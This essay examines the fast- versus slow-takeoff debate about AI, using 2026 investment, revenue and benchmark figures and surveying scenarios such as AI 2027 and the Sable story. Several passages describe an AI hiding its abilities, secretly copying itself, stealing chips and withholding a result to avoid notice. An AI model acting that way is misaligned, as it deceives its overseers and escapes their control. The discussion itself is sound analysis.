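Yudkowsky's best-known admissions of error about the pace of AI concern capability. In the 2021 exchange he said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further from Hanson's view than he himself had predicted, which was an error on his part. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from "village idiot" to Einstein. This concession matters for takeoff speed because Christiano had predicted a slow passage through the human range. It doesn't show whether the spending surprised Yudkowsky.

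Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left fewer statements to check. In remarks that another colleague published in 2018, Soares said that people would build AI in different ways and that some of the systems would improve along very steep curves. He said a new system might sometimes overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after it started working. He was comparing designs and did not mention budgets, so the denial holds for those remarks.

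### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

Other writers combined heavy investment with a rapid takeoff from the start. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, reported several times hearing the objection that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had unrealistically imagined one project's AI exploding in capability all by itself. As his title suggests, he thought one project could still gain an overwhelming lead even if takeoff was gradual.

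In August 2021, a month before Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. For 2023, he predicted that the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use a significant share of the chips made by companies such as Nvidia. He expected venture capital to flood into AI start-ups, and revenue to be high enough to recover the cost of training within about a year.

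This was a good forecast of how the boom began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. But Kokotajlo badly underestimated how long the boom would keep growing. He expected models to stop growing much in 2024 and the excitement to fade as products disappointed people. Instead, the four largest technology companies spent about $250 billion on capital projects that year, and they are on course to spend nearly three times as much in 2026.

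The 2021 story ends in 2026, before any takeoff. Kokotajlo said he meant to continue it until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, and in 2025 he and several colleagues described a very rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*. The 2021 story shows that a writer who took such outcomes seriously could expect heavy spending beforehand, but it contains no forecast of takeoff speed that the boom could test. The denial holds for Kokotajlo on investment, although he predicted too little of it.

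### Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2024

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that enormous investment would lead to AI that could do AI research, which would then compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. The table compares his forecast of annual AI investment worldwide with capital spending by the four largest technology companies, in billions of dollars.

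| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The four companies' spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 150 | about 250 |
| 2026 | 500 | 720–740 (company forecasts) |
| 2028 | 2,000 | not yet known |
| 2030 | 8,000 | not yet known |

Growth rates are a better comparison than levels, because the companies also spend on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, while Aschenbrenner counted AI investment by everyone. His figures rise 3.3-fold from 2024 to 2026, and the companies' spending will have risen about 2.9-fold, so he was nearly right about growth.

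He was also close on revenue. He extrapolated from OpenAI's early growth and estimated that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Anthropic, which wasn't one of the large companies he had in mind, had reached annualised revenue of $65 billion by July and $81 billion by the end of October.

Aschenbrenner treated AI's economic effects separately from investment in it. He thought businesses would need a lot of time and effort to adapt their work to each generation of AI. By the time they had learned to use one, labs might have built an AI that could simply take over a remote worker's job. The value AI produced could then rise suddenly, even though investment and capability had been rising steadily for years. His forecast allows for hundreds of billions of dollars in spending with little effect on output, which is roughly the situation in 2026.

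Aschenbrenner's forecast succeeded, but he made it more than a year into the boom, when anyone could see spending rising and extend the trend. It shows that one person can expect both heavy investment and a rapid takeoff without contradiction. It doesn't show that earlier writers expected both, including Yudkowsky in 2008 or 2021.

Aschenbrenner makes it harder to sort the two camps by how much investment they expected. He thought investment could reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it then doubled every year to reach his figure for 2030, the total from 2026 to 2030 would be about $15.5 trillion, roughly one and a half times the $10 trillion Christiano thought transformative AI would cost in total.

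## The reply that fast takeoff makes no prediction about spending

Yudkowsky expected less investment than AI has received, but his mistake doesn't necessarily count against fast takeoff, because his expectation may not have followed from the theory. Some defenders of fast takeoff argue that it is a theory about what happens after AI crosses a certain threshold. If so, what companies spend before the threshold can neither confirm nor refute it.

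Some of the older arguments do have this form. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky about an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking. He thought the process would either explode or peter out quickly because improvements stopped leading to further ones. A moderate, steady rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. The argument starts when the AI begins to improve itself, and none of its premises concern how rich the builders are or how much earlier systems earned.

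Soares made the same kind of argument about steep improvement curves in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion. He thought the key question was whether early AI would improve mainly through existing systems or through new ones. His example was AlphaZero, which DeepMind built by redesigning AlphaGo rather than just training it for longer. The existing systems could earn a lot or a little in either case.

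### Byrnes's analogy with conservation of energy

In 2023, Christiano complained that fast-takeoff writers, particularly Yudkowsky, were not acknowledging the growth of AI revenue as evidence against their view. They hadn't said how much AI would earn before takeoff, so he guessed a range for them, from $10 million a year (something like ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion (just short of what the slow-takeoff view implies). He treated every tenfold step in that range as equally likely and used this to estimate how far opinion should already have moved.

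Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought a fast takeoff was probable, objected to this guess. He did not regard language models as an early form of the AI that would take off, so in his view Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make.

Byrnes compared this to asking what the law of conservation of energy predicts about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law makes no prediction about it, but that doesn't mean it assigns equal probability to every timescale from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. Physicists work out the half-life from other things they know about atomic nuclei, and if they get it wrong, they have no reason to doubt conservation of energy.

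He was separating a theory from the whole worldview of the person who holds it. He would forecast revenue from language models without relying on his belief in fast takeoff, by looking at what the models could do, how they might improve and how large the relevant markets were.

Under this distinction, if proponents made poor forecasts about investment, that doesn't count against the theory, but it gives readers some reason to trust those proponents less about takeoff. Experiments have tested conservation of energy directly, so nobody has to trust a particular physicist's judgement about it. Nobody has observed what happens beyond the threshold in AI, and many readers rely partly on the judgement of people who have thought about it for years.

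### Weak and strong thinking

Another participant in the same discussion explained why a fast-takeoff theorist might ignore revenue. Suppose weak thinking can do many useful tasks but never develops into general intelligence, while strong thinking does. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a fast takeoff in these terms, with a single insight turning "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". Revenue before that insight would then depend on how many paid tasks happen to suit pattern matchers.

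For someone who accepts this division, revenue shows only how much weak thinking can earn. Predicting revenue from a description of weak thinking requires further assumptions, and if revenue is higher than expected, one of those assumptions may be wrong. The theorist has reason to doubt the division itself only when an AI's work shows a quality of thought that weak thinking should not be able to produce.

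The participant thought Yudkowsky had reacted this way, becoming less certain about how much weak thinking could earn while still believing in the division. The participant gave slow-takeoff writers some credit for expecting the observed growth more confidently.

*Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* illustrates such a division with a thought experiment. One contributor imagines copying the mind of a 12-year-old many times and giving the copies the whole internet and 1,000 years of subjective time to produce useful research. The contributor expects that these copies would probably fail, but that copies of the same person at 19 might succeed because they could divide the work sensibly and reconsider a plan that was going badly. The contributor thinks it plausible, but not certain, that success would come suddenly at some age in between.

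Both groups of copies could earn money from simple clerical work, so their income from it would be weak evidence of whether they could do research. But an employer could find out by giving them some research to do. The division is therefore a reason to look at something other than revenue, and it shouldn't stop people from testing the theory.

### The claim that few people made predictions about the earlier period

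In a later discussion, a commenter who appears to be Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, said that people had always expected the sudden change to begin once AI could do AI research and improve itself. He was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far. But he didn't think the old debate had mostly been about this period, and he knew of nobody who had made particularly strong predictions about it.

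That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2021 "prohibited" remark, or with Christiano's view in 2018 that this period was the main point of disagreement. Another participant in the later discussion suspected that Yudkowsky and others had at least tacitly pictured less AI-driven research before takeoff, because otherwise they and Christiano would have talked past each other less.

The same commenter was also willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's output-doubling test would not show a slow takeoff, because AI systems were growing much faster than the economic value they produced. His version of fast takeoff therefore does predict something about the earlier period.

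Commenters made a related argument in 2025, after Yudkowsky's "village idiot" concession. One pointed out that AI had not yet discernibly affected world output. By Christiano's measure, takeoff had therefore not started, and nobody could have seen much evidence about its speed. If extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years, in a world that AI had barely changed, that would be a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense.

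The current figures do not yet rule out this argument, because the slow-takeoff view requires AI to have a far larger effect on output before the most powerful systems arrive. The sooner those systems arrive, the less time there is for that effect to appear.

### What a claim about speed implies

Christiano first replied to Byrnes that any claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about the time before takeoff. If ordinary AI transforms the world before Byrnes's kind of AI exists, takeoff has been slow. Christiano would also care much less about Byrnes's kind of AI in that case, because it would no longer be the main thing to prepare for. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect earlier AI not to transform the world, and Christiano suggested an upper limit of roughly $10 trillion a year.

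This is a serious problem for the analogy with physics. Forecasting a fast takeoff is like forecasting that a sample of tritium will stay almost intact until a certain moment and then decay all at once. Anyone who made that forecast would have to care how much of the sample had already decayed.

But Christiano's answer concerns AI's effect on the world, whereas the buildout is mostly investment, which companies can make before their AI has had much effect. Christiano did suggest that cost might be a more reliable measure of AI's impact than revenue, particularly if technology companies reinvested most of what their AI produced. At present, though, the spending is largely a bet on future sales. Fast takeoff is therefore compatible with very high investment, but it becomes harder to defend as AI's economic effects grow.

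Byrnes accepted part of the answer. He expected that AI would need to be importantly different from language models before it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had, but he didn't think anyone had learned much about this yet. He thought language models might have as large an effect as the internet and then level off. He put the internet's effect on the economy at over $10 trillion, but thought AI safety researchers would be doing mostly the same work if the internet had never existed.

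Christiano doubted the internet was worth that much, but he was willing to raise his limit to $100 trillion, over four-fifths of the world's current annual output. At that limit, revenue could still grow several hundredfold before it strictly ruled out fast takeoff.

### Where weak AI stops earning

Christiano then asked where Byrnes expected language models to level off, and whether reaching $10 billion or $100 billion a year in revenue would be any evidence. If Byrnes was certain that the limit lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Christiano wanted to know what principle made the lower figure possible and the higher one impossible. A theorist who never answers can raise the limit whenever revenue reaches it, so nothing can test the theory until takeoff itself. Christiano thought that somebody shameless enough could keep denying that AI did any real thinking until the end.

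Byrnes replied by pointing to the translation industry, which he put at $60 billion a year. Tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so he argued that it would have been very unreasonable to predict that weak AI would never earn $1 billion, roughly what Christiano thought large AI models would earn in 2023. Byrnes concluded that both sides should have expected weak AI to earn that much, and that the prediction worth testing was the extraordinary one, that AI would grow into an industry worth over $100 trillion. He admitted that he was guessing about what had been obvious to people in the past.

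Byrnes's argument was reasonable when revenue was $1 billion, but it is weaker now. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is more than twice his figure for the entire translation industry. He also called $1 billion a drop in the bucket compared with the information technology industry, at over $1 trillion a year, but the two companies' sales are no longer negligible by that standard. Fast-takeoff writers can still say that weak AI was always likely to earn this much, but ideally they would have said so beforehand. Yudkowsky has some claim to have done so, since in 2021 he allowed that AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

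Christiano anticipated the complaint that his method was unfair because rising revenue could only count against fast takeoff. He imagined Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment before then. Bob's view inevitably becomes less likely as time passes without the world ending. Fast-takeoff writers are in Bob's position if they think the jump could come at almost any level of revenue.

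But the evidence could have gone the other way, as Christiano accepted in 2021. A sharp jump in capability while revenue was still small would have settled the matter in Yudkowsky's favour.

Christiano described one realistic way to expect fast takeoff without predicting anything about the limits of existing systems. A person might have independent reasons to think that a much more powerful kind of AI will arrive very soon, leaving weak AI too little time to have much effect first. Christiano said that if Byrnes put the typical wait for brain-like AI at under ten years, most of their disagreement would be about that estimate. Someone who holds this view is making a prediction about dates instead of revenue, and the view becomes less plausible if the years pass without such an AI.

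### Surprise at language models

Christiano also doubted that people who believed in the weak/strong division could reliably tell which side of it an AI was on. In his experience, language models had generally surprised them, and their concrete forecasts had not matched events. He had heard only vague accounts of the division and asked for a description of tasks that language models couldn't do. He had not found it obvious in advance that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or write code well enough to help professional programmers.

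Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models, including himself, had to change their mind. But he thought they would then learn little more from the revenue figures. That may be true of someone who judges AI's abilities accurately. For everyone else, revenue is a useful check, because customers will pay for work whether or not a theorist counts it as real thinking.

People still make this division in 2026, and now apply it to much more impressive work. OpenAI's AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* describes this and other AI results in mathematics as extremely laborious constructions that AI assembled from known pieces using known approaches. Ruthenis sees no equivalent so far of "move 37", AlphaGo's famously original move against Lee Sedol.

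Ruthenis also considers whether a new idea is just many ordinary steps put together. If so, enough weak thinking adds up to strong thinking, and the division no longer gives any reason to expect a jump.

The division may still be correct, but weak thinking now has to include work that no human mathematician had managed. Someone who decides this only after seeing the result has not tested the division. To test it fairly, they would have to say beforehand which problems weak thinking could solve.

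### What a believer would have to state in advance

A fast-takeoff writer could make the theory testable by naming a revenue ceiling, for example by predicting that language models will never earn $1 trillion a year without some fundamentally new kind of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together would pass that figure after about three more doublings of their combined revenue. The writer would have to derive the ceiling from what weak thinking can't do, since otherwise it would be easy to replace with a higher one.

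In 2023, Byrnes mostly expected language models to level off at a point where they assisted capable people without replacing them, though he kept many of the details private and said he could be completely wrong. To test this, he would need to name particular jobs and say how an outsider could tell assistance from replacement.

Predictions about tasks would suit the theory better than predictions about revenue, because the theory concerns the quality of thinking. They would have to be about tasks that no AI has yet done, and specific enough for a critic to judge the result. The theorist would also need to say whether success would mean giving up the division or concluding that the AI had crossed the threshold. In the second case a jump should follow, and the theorist would have to say how soon.

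## The reply that the jump will happen inside a well-funded lab

Most of the newer fast-takeoff scenarios keep the sharp jump but no longer have a small team produce it. They are set in a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, and the lab's AI crosses some threshold before the rest of the world has seen it. Writers who expect this don't need to explain away the buildout, because the jump they describe requires a company with an enormous number of chips, and the buildout has produced several such companies.

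They disagree about what the lab's money does, though, and about whether the people inside the lab would see a jump at all.

### Four versions of the scenario

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched a takeoff at DeepMind. An AI there has been helping with a dozen or so experiments on smaller AIs. Staff set its successor to work on itself, and the result is much better at redesigning AIs. The staff get excited, give the project ten times as much computing time, and decide against alerting "Holden" (presumably Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large funder of AI safety research). The enlarged system becomes broadly intelligent and realises it should hide its abilities. It builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, which steals more chips and keeps improving.

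Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility among many. In his scenario, the large investment comes only after the exciting result. In the same comments, he also imagined a board deciding to commit fully and spend $100 million on scaling up an AI, an amount Anthropic now spends in about half a day at its third-quarter rate.

In Aschenbrenner's account, the investment comes before the jump. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, with more of them running models than training them. He argued that once an AI could do AI research, those chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab. Better algorithms were already making AI about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He thought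 the automated researchers could achieve that gain in a year or less. He assumed the extra labour would speed up progress only about ten times, because experiments also need chips. The jump he describes comes from accelerating existing trends and doesn't require a secret discovery.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In 2026 it has revenue of $35 billion and uses computing equipment that costs about $200 billion to own. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, and from 2027 it keeps the best ones to itself. The table shows how many times faster AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

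| Date in the scenario | Newest model inside OpenBrain | Speed of algorithmic progress | Best OpenBrain model on public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best person at every mental task by December 2027. The scenario's authors called 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they moved their forecast for the full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Anthropic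 will pass OpenBrain's 2026 revenue if its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third.

The sharpest jump comes in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable by a new method, so nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. The copies share memories, so they work more like one enormous mind than like 200,000 people talking. According to passages collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable thinks over a trillion units of thought in that time. At one word per unit, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. Sable could also solve a famous mathematical problem but doesn't, because the solution would attract attention.

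If each chip rents for $3 an hour, Sable's sixteen hours would cost about $10 million. Many companies could pay that, but very few have 200,000 chips available for one task. AI in Context retold the story in a video, but left out the new method and made Sable many separate copies of something closer to a present-day model. It thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

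### How money could produce a jump

A lab's spending can rise smoothly while its models improve in steps, because a new generation often has to wait for a large new block of chips. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many. Its fictional Agent-1 takes 200 times as many as GPT-4. If a threshold lay within one of those gaps, a lab could start a training run well below it and finish well above it.

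People inside the lab would see a more gradual change, because they can test a model while it is still training and keep updating it afterwards. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models never really finish training, and by June 2027 the company has replaced giant new training runs with near-continuous improvement. Much of the jump would then be apparent only to outsiders, who see one model and then, months later, a much better one.

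Yudkowsky and Christiano had a small version of this argument in 2021 about OpenAI's Codex. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, but he was comparing it with the previous assistant on sale, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, and thought the size of each visible step depended on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

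The lab can also use a new model internally before selling it to anyone. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, emphasized this in a 2025 reply to critics who expected AI to spread slowly. Hospitals and courts adopt new software cautiously, but AI labs face little regulation and have staff who are very good at using AI, so they can use their newest models at once. Yudkowsky himself argued that regulators would hold back AI's economic effects, but a lab doesn't need a regulator's approval to have its model write code for the next one.

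A company can also reassign the chips in its existing data centres faster than it can build new ones. Aschenbrenner suggested that automated researchers might find ways to train models on all the chips that normally serve customers, which he thought would give them at least ten times more computing power.

How much a project can grow this way depends on how much of the lab's computing it already uses. A project with a tenth of the lab's chips can grow tenfold if it gets all of them, but one with half of them can only double. Yudkowsky's tenfold increase is therefore possible for a side project but not for a training run that already fills most of the company's data centres. Even in *AI 2027*, where American officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain, the seizures would raise its share of the world's AI computing only from 20% to 50%.

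Moving the chips would also be expensive and hard to hide. Labs earn revenue by running models for customers, who would notice within minutes if the models stopped responding. A lab could shift some of its capacity quietly, but probably not most of it.

### What the move into the lab concedes

Christiano's 2018 definitions already counted continuous acceleration inside "a large firm" as slow takeoff. His definition of fast takeoff required a small group, so anyone who argues that the takeoff will happen inside a company with thousands of employees has dropped that requirement and can only dispute whether the acceleration will be continuous.

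Some of these writers don't expect a discontinuity inside the lab either. A critic had predicted that AI's role in research would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins, and AI Futures Project agreed that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It expected growth to be continuous but extremely fast, and compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is a terrible place to ski even though it rises gradually from each millimetre to the next.

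*AI 2027* therefore describes a slow takeoff by the wording of Christiano's definition, but probably a fast one by his output-doubling test, because less than two years pass between an economy that AI has barely changed and an AI that surpasses everyone. The definition and the test lead to different classifications whenever a large company improves its AI smoothly but keeps the results from the rest of the economy. Christiano didn't require AI to spread widely, but he expected the companies to become a big part of the economy.

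The lab reply therefore covers two disagreements. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* mostly accept Christiano's picture of steady acceleration but dispute its pace. Christiano guessed that when AI first contributed as much to research as people did, it would take about a year to become twice as useful, and that later doublings might take six months and then three. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research speed rises from 3 to 50 times normal between January and September 2027, doubling about every two months.

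Yudkowsky's sketch and the Sable story still include a sharp jump that would surprise even the lab's own staff. Christiano objected that before any system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so. Placing the jump inside a lab doesn't answer him, because the lab would have built the earlier system too. Yudkowsky needs a threshold below which self-improvement fades out, as a chain reaction does in a nuclear reactor below criticality, and such a threshold wouldn't depend on who owns the chips.

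Christiano did describe one route to a sudden takeoff that fits a rich lab. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't for some reason other than its abilities, and that changed one day, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely. Unused potential would have built up in the meantime. Labs now use their own models as soon as they can instead, which releases that potential gradually.

### How far ahead the leading lab is, and how long it waits

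The lab scenarios need one company to get ahead of the others. In cybersecurity, where outside testers have compared the labs closely, the leads in 2026 were a matter of months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular of how capable GLM 5.2 is. They placed this open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* puts the gap between Chinese and American models at an estimated seven months.

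Those gaps behind the American leaders fall within the lag of three to nine months that *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain's rivals. The American leaders are closer to each other.

A six-month lead amounts to only six months of progress while every lab moves at the normal rate. In *AI 2027* it becomes decisive because the leader speeds up first. By June 2027, OpenBrain's overall progress is about five times the normal rate (its algorithms improve ten times faster, but its supply of chips does not keep pace). If it held that rate for six months, a rival six months behind would be behind by two and a half years of normal progress. Present leads are large enough for the scenario to work, but only if the speed-up comes and the leader keeps its methods from leaking. OpenBrain fails to prevent leaks, and Chinese spies steal its Agent-2 model.

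The gap between internal and released models has been shorter than in the fiction. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations on April 7, 2026. It released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on June 9, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public waited nine weeks, plus however long Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview. In the fiction, the public waits four months for a smaller version of OpenBrain's Agent-3 and never gets Agent-2.

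In April 2026, Anthropic also publicly described the model it was holding back, Mythos Preview. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, published its own finding that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, only a few dozen officials, some Chinese spies and an inner circle at the company that built Agent-2 know what it can do.

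Frequent releases also make a secret jump harder. Opus 4.6 came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so any hidden gain in capability had little time to grow. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict their released models' strongest hacking abilities to approved users, so an outsider who tested only the public version would underestimate what the labs have.

A lab could still change its release habits. A company that thought its model could do most of its research would have a strong reason to stop releasing it, which would leave competitors less to copy. The 2026 record comes from labs that wanted customers and mostly needed to show them something new.

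### Mythos Preview and the seven-month lead

Mythos Preview is the nearest thing so far to a test of the lab reply, because a rich company produced a model well above trend and used it before the public could. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured how far above trend it was. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of them test exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Scores on the index had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

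Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use for this work. As with AlphaGo, a better system arrived together with a lot of extra money, so the rise may partly reflect how hard people were looking. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

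Seven months is a small jump by the standards of this debate. Christiano eventually estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, about 17 times as much. People also noticed Mythos Preview because it was exceptionally good at hacking. With several labs releasing models every few months, and many skills to measure, one of them was bound to be half a year ahead on something, even if progress was basically smooth.

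In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam using Epoch's index of general capability. Naam found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but did not speed up the trend for all labs together. Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and was now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the analysis meant much. If Naam was right, part of the apparent leap was Anthropic catching up. That part doesn't support the lab scenarios, which require a lab to go far beyond what anyone already has.

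Some evidence is more favourable to the fast-takeoff side. Epoch distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic released in April. A lab can evidently improve a single model a lot before outsiders get it. This case still differs greatly from Sable's, because the early version was a strong intermediate step of the kind Christiano expected.

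Mythos Preview could also often write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who was undecided about whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities, made the general point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight-line progress on a graph can still bring a huge jump in practical impact. A seven-month lead is modest on the index, but it was enough for Anthropic to restrict the model and organise a large effort to repair software first.

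In its later piece, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also rose far above the old cyber trend, which counts against a lasting lead for one lab. If one lab had crossed a threshold and pulled away, its rival should have stayed behind. Two labs making similar jumps within months looks more like progress speeding up across the whole frontier, which both sides can accept.

So the Mythos result barely favours either side on the main question. Slow-takeoff writers should expect roughly this result from a noisy but continuous trend, and fast-takeoff writers never said that the first measured jump would be decisive. The result does show that progress can reach the public in lumps, and that a lab may have an important new ability for weeks or months before most people can use it. A model several years ahead of trend, with no rival close to it a year later, would be much harder to fit into the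 slow-takeoff view.

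## The reply that the money is going to the wrong approach

The lab scenarios depend on the buildout, but other fast-takeoff writers think it has little to do with the jump. They expect the industry to keep spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on language models while a few people working on something else make the invention that produces the jump. If they are right, a spending boom and a sharp jump can coexist, because the jump doesn't come from the spending.

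### Undiscovered secrets

Yudkowsky's remark in September 2021 about a strange prototype beside a trillion dollars of AI research rested on a general claim about investment. Late in his exchange with Christiano, he wrote that advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". His examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and, compared with all military research, the first atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) and bomb. A trillion dollars can leave gaps if most of it goes to the same few designs.

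The next day Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks innovators have to believe in secrets, meaning things that people could find out but hardly anyone yet knows. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view left no room for secrets about AI, because it ruled out anyone spending $1 billion on computing for the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He argued that this would require many powerful companies to know the right approach, know how profitable it was and already be spending on it. He had invented a fictional world that works this way, where vaccine factories are ready before a pandemic because somebody has calculated that they will be profitable. He accepted that a few real industries, such as chipmaking, come close, but he objected to assuming that AI would be one of them.

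He thought the secret was a core of generality, a compact set of mechanisms that makes a system competent in nearly all domains at once. He suggested that the first system to have it might do no better than others on popular tasks but improve much faster on tasks few people cared about, so an industry focused on popular tests could miss it.

Christiano did not believe in the strange, powerful prototype. He argued that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should appear just as suddenly. He allowed that a new competitor could produce a large surprise by improving faster than the leader. The size of the surprise would depend on when people switched to the newcomer, and he was betting that they would switch while it was still slightly worse.

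Yudkowsky also attributes to Christiano a stronger claim than Christiano's argument needs. Christiano can accept that AI research is full of secrets, as long as very few of them are worth vastly more than they cost when somebody first makes them work.

Neither of Yudkowsky's examples was both cheap and immediately decisive. The Wright Flyer was cheap, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives its top speed as about 30 miles an hour. Ocean liners were averaging that speed by 1909, so even a Flyer able to cross the Atlantic would have been only about six years ahead of them. The atomic bomb was decisive at once, but the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The first nuclear pile, part of the same project, produced almost no usable power.

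### Byrnes's case for a different learning algorithm

Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that revenue from language models was poor evidence about takeoff, has worked out this reply in the most detail. In June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defended the old scenario in which a small team builds the first superintelligence with little computing power. Byrnes knew that most AI safety researchers considered that scenario very unlikely or already refuted.

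Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. Nobody knows how the algorithm works; neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, and the simulations based on them are very simple. He argues that someone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences and running large companies.

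Byrnes makes the same argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt that the cortex is so important. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that little evolution separates people from other apes, and he adds that the brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. He thinks AI companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

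Byrnes expects an AI with this core to take up new work as people do, without people or other AIs having to adapt it to each job. He reasons that a person can learn industrial design without anybody first redesigning the human brain. Many economists think people will have to adapt AI to each new job, while researchers who expect language models to become superintelligent think other AIs will do the adapting.

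The brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the system's algorithm is very different from those already in use. One reader of the post, who had worked on models of structures deeper in the brain, thought the cortex did roughly what a language model does and that the deeper structures accounted for most of the difference between the brain and a language model. If so, powerful AI might be a language model with some parts added, and the existing companies would be well placed to build it.

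### How little money the jump would need

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about as much computing as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training. He bases this on his opinions about what the brain computes, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend it at length. He also expects training to take 1,000 times less computing than the language models of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is about 2 × 10²² operations. In practice, he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the training run would last

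2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

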